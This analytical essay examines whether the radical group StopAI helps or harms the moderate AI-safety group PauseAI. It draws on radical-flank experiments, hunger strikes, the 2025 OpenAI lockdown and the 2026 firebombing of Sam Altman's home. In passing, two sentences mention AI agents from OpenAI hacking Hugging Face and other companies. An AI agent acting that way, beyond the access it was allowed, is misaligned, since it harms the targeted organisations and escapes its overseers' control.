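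Callender expected to win through publicity, saying it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to go more than 40 days. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reported that a second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and that several people skipped Thanksgiving dinner with him in solidarity. He was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) pointed out that few AI safety advocates are open to drastic measures, despite how urgent they say the danger is. Holly Elmore had offered one explanation in 2024, when she said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

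### Is a hunger strike moderate or radical?

A hunger strike is legal and doesn't stop anyone from getting to work, so it would not break PauseAI's rules. Transformer expected the movement to split over protests that are nonviolent but illegal, which would put the strikers on PauseAI's side.

A tactic can be radical because other people in the movement reject it, and many rejected the hunger strikes. They objected to the self-harm, to the chance that vulnerable people would copy it, and to the attempt to make an executive look responsible for someone's suffering. Wynd Kaufmyn of StopAI saw hunger strikes and blockades as part of the same set of methods. When Morgan asked about her goal for the group, she said she wanted people to stand up to billionaires "through civil disobedience, a hunger strike, however".

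How radical a strike is probably depends most on its length. Parker's four-day strike was close to a vigil. Sheremet's fast was harder, but its time limit meant Google did not have to fear his death. Reichstadter at first said he would fast until Amodei met him, which put much more pressure on Anthropic and was much more dangerous for him.

The strikes should therefore do PauseAI less harm by association than padlocking a company's doors would, since an opponent cannot point to a blocked exit or a conviction. But Reichstadter made that distinction harder to keep when, on the ninth day of his lawful protest, he urged people to lock the AI companies' doors shut. He had already done so himself, as a congressional aide who looked him up after reading about the fast would soon find.

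## What do studies of other movements predict for these two groups?

No published experiment seems to have asked people about PauseAI or StopAI by name, so the closest evidence comes from studies of animal rights and climate groups. In those studies, activists who used extreme tactics lost support but sometimes slightly increased support for a more moderate group in the same movement. That increase depended on people knowing both groups and telling them apart.

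### Experiments on moderate and radical groups

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments, one about animal rights with 1,116 participants and one about climate change with 1,656. Every participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly gave the first group mild or radical goals and mild or radical tactics. The second group was moderate and its description never changed, so any difference in how people rated it came from what they had read about the first group.

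The animal rights experiment varied the first group's goals and tactics. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating and using animals. When its tactics were mild, it held marches and teach-ins. When they were radical, its activists had blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and thrown blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and some had advocated violence. The moderate group demonstrated peacefully and told citizens how to put pressure on their representatives, much as PauseAI does.

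The climate experiment followed the same plan. Depending on the version, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of them within one. The radical activists in the experiment had damaged fossil fuel companies' property and thrown stones and bottles at employees' cars.

The moderate group did better in both experiments when the other group used radical tactics:

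| Average rating of the moderate group | Other group used mild tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: identification with the group | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Climate: willingness to act for it | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| Climate: how radical its tactics seemed | 19.1 | 14.9 |

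These gains are small. The four-point rise in the climate experiment was about a seventh of the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers varied), which was about 28 points. The rise in the animal rights experiment was about as large relative to its standard deviation. Each gain was about the same size among Republicans, Democrats and independents, which is encouraging for a cause whose well-known supporters include both Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon.

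The radical group's goals had little effect on how people saw the moderate group. In the climate experiment, radical goals made no significant difference to any rating of the moderate group, and in the animal rights experiment they made people identify with it only slightly more. The researchers suspect that the public treats tactics as better evidence of what a group is like, because tactics are things the group has done, while it can choose how to describe its goals. These results suggest that StopAI's use of a padlock should change PauseAI's image more than its demand for a permanent ban does.

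In the animal rights experiment, radical goals reduced support for the radical group itself more than radical tactics did. Radical goals cut its support from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. So StopAI may lose more supporters over its demand for a permanent ban than over its blockades, even though the blockades affect PauseAI more.

StopAI has both radical tactics and radical goals, which may make it less useful to PauseAI. The first climate group's radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 5.1 points when its goals were mild, but by only 2.6 when its goals were already radical. In the animal rights experiment, the gain fell from 0.42 to 0.05. Chance could explain both differences. If they are real, someone who already knows that StopAI wants to ban AGI forever may find PauseAI reasonable by comparison, whether or not StopAI holds a blockade.

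### How far the experiments apply to AI

The study made the two groups easy to tell apart. Participants read about one and then the other within minutes, and answered questions to check that they had understood each description. The groups had different names, such as "Climate Action Today" and "Global Warming Warning". A voter might see a headline about StopAI in August and a PauseAI leaflet in November without knowing that they are two organisations. Simpson and colleagues expected that a longer gap between learning about the two groups might make people more likely to judge the second by the first.

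They also found a trace of that guilt by association in their own climate data. Radical tactics made participants think that other people supported the moderate group, and this belief raised their own support. After the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. The contrast effect was stronger overall, but some participants probably judged the moderates by the radicals' behaviour even with both descriptions in front of them.

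Two features of the experiments make their results harder to apply to StopAI. The comparison movement had two moderate groups, so the experiments don't show what PauseAI's reputation would be if StopAI had never existed. The radicals in the experiments also threw stones or blood, while StopAI's protesters chained a door on a Saturday and sat in front of it. A milder radical group should contrast less with the moderate one, though it would also give people less reason to turn against the whole movement.

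In the experiments, nobody tried to distance the moderate group from the radical one or to link them, as activists and their opponents do in real campaigns. Simpson and colleagues thought that moderates might have gained more support by disowning the radicals, and that opponents could cancel or reverse the gain by convincing the public that the two groups were the same. They advised moderates to draw attention to differences in tactics, which PauseAI US already does.

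### Why extreme protest still costs the protesters support

An earlier series of experiments appears to point the other way. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in *The activist's dilemma* that people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, because they saw the protesters as less like themselves. They ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia. The movements included animal rights activists, opponents of Donald Trump and opponents of abortion, and the extreme protests included blocking highways and vandalising property.

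In an early draft of the work, participants read about a fictional animal rights group whose activists marched peacefully, broke the law, or broke it in a more extreme way. Average support was 3.07 for the marchers, 2.60 for the lawbreakers and 2.62 for the more extreme lawbreakers. Since support was about the same for both kinds of lawbreaking, StopAI may not have saved itself much unpopularity by staying nonviolent. But this was a single experiment about an invented group, and participants did identify less with the activists as the protests became more extreme.

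The two sets of experiments, both of which Feinberg and Willer worked on, are compatible because they measured support for different groups. Feinberg and his colleagues asked about the movement that had staged the extreme protest, while Simpson and colleagues asked about a second group that had not. Simpson and colleagues also found that radical tactics reduced support for the radical group itself. Reading about the padlock can therefore make a person think less of StopAI and better of PauseAI.

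Studies disagree about whether extreme protest lowers support for the cause itself. It did in five of the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma*, but Simpson and colleagues found no drop in support for climate policy or eating less meat. This may be because their participants always read about a moderate group as well, and could reject the radicals without rejecting the cause. If so, StopAI is most likely to reduce support for AI regulation among people who have heard of StopAI but no other campaigners.

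Activists may misjudge how extreme tactics affect popular support. In the same early draft, self-described political activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these would win popular support. StopAI's founders believed something similar when they planned both to barricade offices and to recruit 12 million Americans.

James Ozden, who founded the research organisation Social Change Lab, objects that experiments of this kind leave out the main benefit of disruption, which is reaching more people. His critique, summarised in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, is that the researchers show the protest to everyone, whereas outside the laboratory a quiet march reaches almost nobody. A blockade may persuade each viewer less and still do more in total if it has many more viewers. This criticism is fair, though it applies better to an obscure cause than to a famous one. But if the average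 viewer reacts unfavourably, a larger audience makes things worse, unless the attention has some other use, such as getting the subject discussed at all.

Feinberg accepts that extreme action brings attention. In *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements*, he suggested that a little-known movement might begin with more extreme action and become more moderate later. StopAI's shift from OpenAI's doors to City Hall roughly follows this order. But it remained little known through most of the extreme phase, so it suffered the drawbacks of disruption without getting much attention.

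In two later experiments, reported in *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024), participants read fake newspaper articles about protests, some with a radical flank and some without. The protests were against cuts to sustainable catering at a British university (485 participants) and against fracking in the United States (455). The radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one its only effect was to lower support for the radicals. Participants in the American experiment who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. So people already worried about AI may react most strongly to StopAI, which fits the heated arguments about the group on AI safety forums.

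### Just Stop Oil and the M25

The British group Social Change Lab tested the radical flank effect during a real protest. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway that circles London. YouGov polled a nationally representative panel of 1,415 people before and after. Social Change Lab found that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went together with greater identification with, and support for, Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group. The change took two weeks. The study has since passed peer review.

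This is the best real-world evidence for a positive radical flank effect. It is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments, because we can't see how opinion would have changed without the blockade. The annual United Nations climate summit opened in Egypt the same week. People who followed the news closely would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth because of the summit.

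Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors. That American charity has financed disruptive climate groups, including Just Stop Oil. The connection doesn't make the result wrong, but independent researchers ought to repeat the study.

Friends of the Earth was much better placed to benefit from a radical group than PauseAI is. It has campaigned in Britain for half a century, and few people would confuse it with Just Stop Oil. PauseAI lacks that separate identity from StopAI. Just Stop Oil was also on the national news every day of its campaign and annoyed thousands of drivers. StopAI's blockades inconvenienced a few OpenAI employees at most, and the group became known abroad only when Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail.

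Insulate Britain combined a modest, fairly uncontroversial goal with disruptive tactics. In autumn 2021 its members blocked the M25 and other roads to demand that the government insulate people's homes. Polls found that most people opposed the blockades, and courts jailed several members for defying an injunction. This agrees with *The activist's dilemma* about support for radical groups and with Simpson and colleagues about tactics, since a reasonable demand did not protect the group's reputation. The case is weak evidence about flank effects, because the polls covered Insulate Britain and not the charities and policy groups that had campaigned for insulation without disruption.

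The government did announce another £1 billion for home insulation in November 2022. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sent heating bills soaring, which is a simpler explanation than protests a year earlier. It would be just as hard to credit StopAI if a government restricted AI now, because the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be the more obvious reason.

### What researchers have measured about AI

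Research on AI activism has so far focused on its size and message. The 2025 Social Change Lab report *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, by Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, described a small movement, concentrated in richer countries and divided between people who work on present harms and people who fear extinction. A passage quoted by Transformer described most advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Social Change Lab added in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that local fights over AI, such as campaigns against facial recognition, had not yet joined together as climate campaigns had.

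Flank effects depend on people seeing both groups as parts of one movement, so the lack of a recognised movement could weaken both helpful and harmful effects. But Simpson and colleagues point out that the public's categories tend to be vague. People who know little about either group may lump them together because both have "AI" in their names.

Social Change Lab's largest AI experiment, from March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about one of eleven harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act on it. According to a forum summary, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index, at 100, and human extinction lowest, at 14. Job losses scored 58, although people tend to mention them first when asked what worries them. The index seems to rank the harms against one another, so a score of 14 does not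 mean that 14 percent of people would act. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Some other findings were less discouraging for people who worry about extinction. According to a policy advocate who follows this research, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Social Change Lab research seen by Transformer also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The advocate added that anger predicted action in the trial, while anxiety and fatalism did not.

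Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also found extinction the weakest theme in message tests with 1,063 people, and it came last in every demographic group. They disagreed with the later trial about jobs, which they found among the most mobilising themes, along with harm to children. The two studies used different messages, participants and measures of mobilisation, so the ranking of jobs is unsettled.

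This is awkward for both groups, because both were founded out of fear of extinction. StopAI's newer message about surveillance, weapons and jobs, and its anger at corporations, may appeal to the public more than PauseAI's message, if the blockades don't put people off. But the trial didn't test any protest, tactic or organisation, so it can't show which group a newly angry person would join.

The forum summary goes too far in using PauseAI's record as confirmation. It contrasts the roughly 300 people at the London march of February 2026 with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered over 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes far less time than marching, so the difference in numbers is not a fair measure of the two messages. The Pennsylvania campaign had the bigger advantage of opposing a specific project that local officials had the power to refuse.

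The same summary cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which stories about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate harms. So PauseAI probably does not hurt campaigners on jobs or bias by talking about extinction, though it may recruit fewer people that way.

The message research also suggests that if PauseAI's support rises while StopAI is in the news, the cause could be news about autonomous weapons in the same period.

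### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people rate their support for PauseAI out of 100. Only 50 have heard of StopAI, so it has no effect on the other 950. Among the 50, those who can tell the groups apart rate PauseAI 4 points higher because of the contrast, while those who think the groups are the same, or nearly the same, rate it 10 points lower. These numbers are made up, except that the 4-point gain roughly matches the climate experiment.

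If *c* is the share of the 50 who confuse the groups, their average change is 4(1 − *c*) − 10*c*, or 4 − 14*c*. So StopAI helps PauseAI when *c* is below 4/14, or about 29 percent, and harms it when *c* is higher.

| Of the 50, how many confuse the groups | Average change across all 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 points |
| 5 | +0.13 |
| 14 | about 0 |
| 25 | −0.15 |
| 50 | −0.50 |

The break-even point depends on how the gain compares with the loss. If PauseAI lost only 4 points per confused person, StopAI would help until half of the 50 were confused. If it lost 20, the effect would turn negative once about 17 percent were confused. Nobody has measured the loss for AI groups, and it could be larger after a violent incident than after a sit-in, so the 29 percent is only an illustration.

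The effect is tiny in every row, because so few people have heard of StopAI. Even in the worst case, PauseAI loses half a point, which a survey of 1,000 people could not detect. If answers varied as much as in the climate experiment, the survey could measure the average only to within about 1.7 points either way. Someone who polled the public before and after StopAI's next blockade would very likely find no change, and could not tell whether the effect was slightly positive, slightly negative, or absent.

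This would change if StopAI became famous. If 500 of the 1,000 people had heard of StopAI and half of them confused the two groups, PauseAI would lose 1.5 points. StopAI could therefore harm PauseAI more by becoming famous than by becoming more extreme, unless PauseAI became famous for something different at the same time.

The example's least realistic assumption is that everyone's opinion is equally important. The 50 people who have heard of StopAI are more likely than average to be journalists, congressional aides, AI researchers, donors or people already thinking of joining a protest. A half-point change in national opinion is negligible, but if five of the 50 decide which groups get meetings or grants, their reaction could matter more to PauseAI than everyone else's combined.

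### Four signs to look for

The studies suggest four things to check before crediting StopAI with helping PauseAI, or blaming it for harm.

A survey should first ask separately whether people have heard of PauseAI and StopAI, and include an invented name, because some respondents claim to know any group that sounds plausible. If many more people know StopAI than PauseAI, the flank experiments are a poor guide and *The activist's dilemma* is a better one.

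The next thing to measure is distinction, or whether people who know both groups can tell them apart. Asking "Which of these groups chained the doors of OpenAI?" would be enough to test this. Press articles that confuse the two groups are a rougher sign, since one article can mislead thousands of readers, or none if they don't remember the name. Whether StopAI helps or harms PauseAI depends on distinction, so a poll that measures only recognition cannot show which it is doing.

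The next piece of evidence is any change in support for PauseAI or for the laws that moderates want. If StopAI caused the change, it should follow something StopAI did and be larger among people who noticed the action than among those who didn't. That pattern would help rule out other causes. Donations and new volunteers are useful evidence too, but they come from people who were probably sympathetic already.

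These experiments did not measure whether a radical group affects a moderate group's access to policymakers. Simpson and colleagues studied public opinion because it can lead to changes in the law, but they noted that movements can also put pressure on institutions directly. Officials could come to view PauseAI more or less favorably without any change in public opinion. The best evidence would be statements from officials or lobbyists naming StopAI as a reason for what they did. But officials rarely explain why they took a meeting, so comparing the dates of PauseAI's meetings with those of StopAI's protests may be the most anyone can do.

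## Did the threat against OpenAI and the attack on Sam Altman's home taint PauseAI?

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by StopAI's co-founder, Sam Kirchner. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The accused, Daniel Moreno-Gama, belonged to neither PauseAI nor StopAI but had posted in online forums run by both. Some journalists then scrutinised the two groups together. PauseAI does not seem to have lost meetings, money or volunteers as a result, although nobody has measured its reputation before and after.

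### The lockdown of November 2025

Shortly before 11 a.m. on Friday 21 November, San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. Goldman reported that callers told police he was threatening to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices. According to WIRED, a police scanner recording included his name and an allegation that he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. OpenAI told employees to stay inside and sent them three pictures of him. It advised anyone leaving to take off their badge and avoid clothes with the company's logo.

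StopAI identified the man as Kirchner in a public statement. It said he had assaulted another member earlier that week for refusing to give him access to the group's money. Kirchner had also renounced nonviolence, and the victim feared that he might get a weapon and use it against AI companies' employees. StopAI said it had kept him from the money, expelled him and told the police about its concerns. Members met him later on the day of the assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. That Friday morning, they found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty. StopAI then alerted security staff at the major American AI companies.

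StopAI's account is milder than what the callers told police. The group said that it knew of no specific threat, and that when its members were last in touch with Kirchner, on the Thursday evening, they did not think he had a weapon or was an immediate danger. A senior member of OpenAI's security team also told staff that there was no sign of "active threat activity". But a friend remembers Kirchner saying, the last time they met, that it was too late for nonviolence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Motståndet mot AI växer* ("Resistance to AI grows") on the Swedish news site Omni.

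Kirchner posted a few hours before the lockdown that he was no longer part of StopAI, but he does not seem to have answered the allegations. Nobody had found him by July 2026, and no later report seems to have given his whereabouts. The warrant for his arrest is for missing a hearing about the blockades that same Friday. Prosecutors do not seem to have charged him over the alleged threat or assault, so no court has tested either allegation.

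StopAI reported its co-founder Kirchner to the police and then told the public. Some readers still found its statement too soft. In it, StopAI told Kirchner that, as far as it knew, he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. One reader replied that Kirchner must no longer work on AI issues in any capacity. Another thought StopAI only meant that he hadn't harmed anyone yet, though StopAI itself said he had just assaulted a colleague.

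In a statement, PauseAI US condemned threats of violence, called StopAI "a completely separate organization" and volunteered that it had once organised a protest with Kirchner. Reporters would probably have found out about the protest anyway, so it was better for PauseAI US to mention it first.

### Did StopAI remove both founders?

On 14 April 2026, four days after the attack on Altman's home, StopAI said it had removed both Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter in 2025. This matches the November statement about Kirchner, but Reichstadter's removal is harder to confirm because Morgan's account of his departure doesn't make clear whether he quit or the group pushed him out.

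Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with StopAI when he spoke at the group's press conference before Wynd Kaufmyn's trial in 2026. Most likely he had no formal position, but StopAI still welcomed him, especially at the trial of Kaufmyn, who had been arrested with him. A reporter who saw him speak there could reasonably have taken him for a member.

Nobody has accused Reichstadter of violence or reported that StopAI removed him for it. Naming him alongside Kirchner in a post about a firebombing made StopAI's break with its past look cleaner, but it was unfair to him. The post is also less convincing if StopAI gave him a microphone a few weeks later.

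### The attack of 10 April 2026

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an affidavit that an FBI agent swore three days after the attack, gives the government's account. According to the affidavit, Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owned, at about 3:37 a.m. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

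He was also carrying a three-part document, a version of which he had apparently emailed to people at his former college. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

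Villalobos mentioned neither PauseAI nor StopAI. She noted that she had included only the facts needed to justify an arrest, so the omission does not show that investigators had found nothing about either group. They could, however, explain his alleged motive without referring to the groups.

### Where the prosecution stands

Moreno-Gama, 20, faces state and federal charges. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, according to Local News Matters, and carry 19 years to life in prison. He pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm (a term that includes firebombs under federal law), which carries up to 10.

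His lawyers don't seem to dispute that he was there. Diamond Ward, his public defender, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She told a court in the spring that he had been seeing a psychiatrist since February and had more than one diagnosis, according to Courthouse News. In July she said he had acute psychosis during the attack. His diagnosis would let him ask for diversion, which is treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing it then.

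The latest court report is ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026), from 8 July. At the hearing it covers, a judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. No news outlet seems to have reported what happened on that date, or any verdict since.

Police have also looked into whether he had help, and searched for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). Nobody has publicly connected her with PauseAI or StopAI. If she turned out to be a member of either group, much of what follows would need revising.

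### What the groups knew about Moreno-Gama

PauseAI gave its account in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). Moreno-Gama had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as moderators normally do after a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realised that investigators might want them.

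PauseAI supplied both the count and the description of the messages, and it has an obvious interest in making the connection look slight. But it also disclosed the warning and the deletions, which an organisation trying to hide something would have left out. Goldman quoted one message, from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many PauseAI volunteers could have written that before a protest or a letter-writing campaign, and it looks sinister only because of what its author allegedly did four months later. Neither PauseAI nor Goldman identified the message that led to the warning.

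His contact with StopAI was briefer. The group said that several months before the attack, he had joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" After someone answered with a firm yes, he stopped using the forum.

Both groups enforced their rules, and neither could have done much more with the information it had. StopAI went to the police about Kirchner because its members knew him and had seen him turn violent. A stranger's question about forum rules would have given the police little to investigate. Still, the only people who seem to have heard the stranger mention violence told him to keep quiet about it, and the conversation ended there. If a moderator had asked why he wanted to know, they might have learned something, or he might just have left sooner.

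PauseAI argued in its statement that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore of StopAI made a similar point to Goldman, saying that nonviolent organising matters more after such an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Moreno-Gama's case is weak support for this, because he had spent two years on the server of a movement that offered him lawful things to do and took up none of them, though his lawyer told AP that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. The argument may still be right, since any people whom PauseAI has talked out of violence would not appear in the news.

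### How the press linked the groups

The clearest evidence of taint is the headline of Goldman's Fortune article, which introduced PauseAI and StopAI as "the anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack on Sam Altman". Goldman reported in her first paragraph that both groups had condemned the violence and that the suspect had never been a member of either, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought that two groups with similar names were connected to a firebombing.

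WIRED had also mentioned the groups together in November, when it listed "Stop AI, No AGI, and Pause AI" as names used by protesters outside AI companies. The article then quoted Kirchner's old remark that people in tech might see PauseAI as radical. A reader could have concluded that the man who had frightened OpenAI's staff was a spokesman for PauseAI.

PauseAI said that "a few online commentators" had falsely called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US complained to Goldman of being "really smeared". She pointed out that he had used the international group's Discord server, which is separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise. That separation helped Elmore in April, but in September the international PauseAI used it against her when it withdrew its endorsement of her leadership.

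Foreign coverage in July was more general. In Israel, קאהאן (2026) wrote in *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (roughly, "A leader of the anti-AI movement has vanished and activists are preparing for war") that organisations opposed to AI were worrying American security agencies. Omni's summary put Kirchner's disappearance, the attack on Altman's home and a shooting in Indianapolis in one story about radicalisation. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots at a politician's house and left a note reading "no data centres". The gunman's complaint was not about extinction, and nobody has linked the shooting to either group. A reader who doesn't know PauseAI would have no reason to think a story about "activists" excludes it.

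Court reporters, however, soon dropped the connection. AP's report on the plea in May and ABC7 San Francisco's report on the July hearing covered Moreno-Gama's hatred of AI companies without mentioning PauseAI or StopAI. The federal prosecutors' press release didn't mention them either. Reporters seem to have mentioned the groups mainly early on, when they knew little about the suspect and his Discord messages were the best available clue.

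### What PauseAI lost

The best-documented harm is that Elmore lost some time in an important week. When she landed in Washington for her meetings with members of Congress, she began getting questions about the suspect. Nobody has reported that a member of Congress cancelled a meeting, but this is only weak evidence that none did, because an aide who had become wary of PauseAI US would probably have given a polite excuse.

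No funder seems to have withdrawn support from PauseAI. Its largest funder, the Future of Life Institute, would have had good reason to say so if it had.

The evidence about volunteers is slightly better. PauseAI's weekly sign-ups doubled after the Hugging Face hack in July, which implies that about 50 people a week were joining before then, in the months after the firebombing. Without a figure from before April, nobody can tell whether the attack slowed recruitment, but any damage was small enough for the next alarming AI news to outweigh it. The people who join are also the least likely to have believed the worst about PauseAI.

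The attack does not seem to have hurt legislation either. In a joint statement in September, the sponsors of state AI safety laws defended those laws by pointing to AI agents that had hacked companies, and showed no sign that an AI critic's alleged attempt to kill someone had made them retreat. An opponent could still use the attack against a bill, and a bill that requires safety reports would be easier to defend than one that requires a pause.

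StopAI's members seem to have felt more exposed. Sizemore told Goldman that some were anxious about getting too closely associated with the attack.

### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blames both groups' warnings of extinction. She told Goldman that when prominent figures insist extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action". Her example from PauseAI was a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore urges activists to understand how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can be radicalised without an explicit call to violence, and that the November lockdown had been a warning.

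PauseAI's usual defence does not answer Weiss-Blatt's complaint, which is about its message. Elmore's rules about signs and sidewalks, and her break with StopAI, show only that PauseAI rejects illegal tactics. After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", Local News Matters reported. PauseAI can easily show that its tactics are peaceful, but it can't stop talking about extinction without giving up its reason for wanting a pause.

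Moreno-Gama's document supports Weiss-Blatt to some extent, since he devoted a section of it to extinction. He had also joined PauseAI's server long before he began seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, so his interest in the subject seems to predate his treatment. But his lawyers attribute the attack to psychosis, and both explanations could be true. A belief that the world is ending can give a delusional person a target without having caused his illness. A trial, if there is one, may produce more evidence.

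The charge also applies to many people outside PauseAI and StopAI. Altman himself has warned of extinction, as have the heads of two rival companies, and frightening claims about AI appear in newspapers, books and the companies' own publications. If talking about extinction makes a speaker partly responsible for violence, then Altman is partly responsible for the attack on his own home, which hardly anyone would accept. It would be fairer to ask whether campaigners present the risk in a way that makes violence seem reasonable, for instance by claiming that extinction is certain and that lawful politics can't prevent it. StopAI's 99 percent figure comes closer to that than anything in PauseAI's proposals.

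Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer and author of *Stop the Machines*, a book about anti-technology extremism, gave Goldman a different view. He saw a clear distinction between people who want to destroy technology by violence and groups that want regulation or a pause, but warned that they are easy to conflate. He thought it would be wrong to blame attacks on the mere existence of these groups. He said the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machines, so ignoring today's critics might make attacks more likely.

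Lubrano's distinction clearly separates PauseAI from violent extremists. It fits StopAI less well, because StopAI wants to destroy existing AI models and permanently ban new ones, though through governments and nonviolent protest. Grouping StopAI with violent extremists because of that goal would be a mistake, but a hurried reporter could more easily make it about StopAI than about a group asking for a treaty.

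Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano disagree less than they seem to. Weiss-Blatt doesn't claim that PauseAI plans violence, and Lubrano doesn't deny that someone might take a warning about extinction as a reason to kill. But Weiss-Blatt wants campaigners to accept responsibility for what their warnings lead to, while Lubrano wants everyone else to engage with the campaigners. Neither has evidence that extinction talk makes violence more or less common, and two cases among many thousands of worried people are too few to settle the question.

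### Are the groups separate enough?

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a radical flank helps moderates only when the two are clearly separate, and that this fails in AI activism because the groups share people and funders. The experiments in the previous section are consistent with his argument, since they kept the two groups distinct by design.

The overlap in people between PauseAI and StopAI supports Leicht's view. Both of StopAI's founders came through PauseAI. Members of the two groups marched together less than three weeks before the attack, and both groups backed another march in July. PauseAI US expelled the founders, but pointing this out also reminds people that they were once part of PauseAI.

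There is less evidence for shared funders, and nobody seems to have named a donor who supports both PauseAI and StopAI. Leicht's point about money applies better to PauseAI and the organisations that lobby for moderate laws, a comparison in which PauseAI is the radical flank. The Future of Life Institute funds PauseAI and also campaigns in its own name, so an opponent could use that funding to link the institute's policy proposals to PauseAI's street protests.

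Reporters connected the groups in April because their names were similar, the suspect had used both forums, and StopAI's co-founder had been in the news five months earlier. None of these reasons depends on staff or money. Even if PauseAI had had no former members in StopAI and no donors in common with anyone, a search for the suspect's name would still have led reporters to its Discord server. So if Leicht means that separate people and funders would be enough, he sets the bar too low, because a group with an open forum also has to answer for strangers who post there.

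Separation from StopAI did help PauseAI US when it faced questions about the attack. Elmore could point to a written ban on violence and a public break with StopAI, both of which came before the attack. PauseAI US would have looked much worse if it had only started drafting its rules that weekend.

### Does violence backfire?

David Krueger, the Montreal researcher who compared Kaufmyn to Rosa Parks, supports civil disobedience but argues that violence would backfire on the movement. He is willing to defend padlocking a door as a protest, so his objection to violence doesn't come from a general dislike of confrontation.

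The aftermath of the April attack mostly supports his view. OpenAI does not seem to have changed its work in response. Altman was able to criticise his opponents' rhetoric while he had public sympathy. The acting attorney general and the FBI condemned the attack, and the U.S. attorney in San Francisco promised to treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Treating it as terrorism would also be a problem for lawful groups if investigators began to investigate everyone who shared Moreno-Gama's fears.

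The climate experiment is some evidence against Krueger's view. Activists who threw stones at employees' cars made a moderate group slightly more popular, so violence may hurt those who commit it without hurting the moderates. But the moderate group in the experiment did not face questions about stone-throwers using its chat server. PauseAI had to answer that kind of question in April, and even a true denial is a poor way to introduce an organisation to people who have never heard of it.

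### Did the taint come through StopAI?

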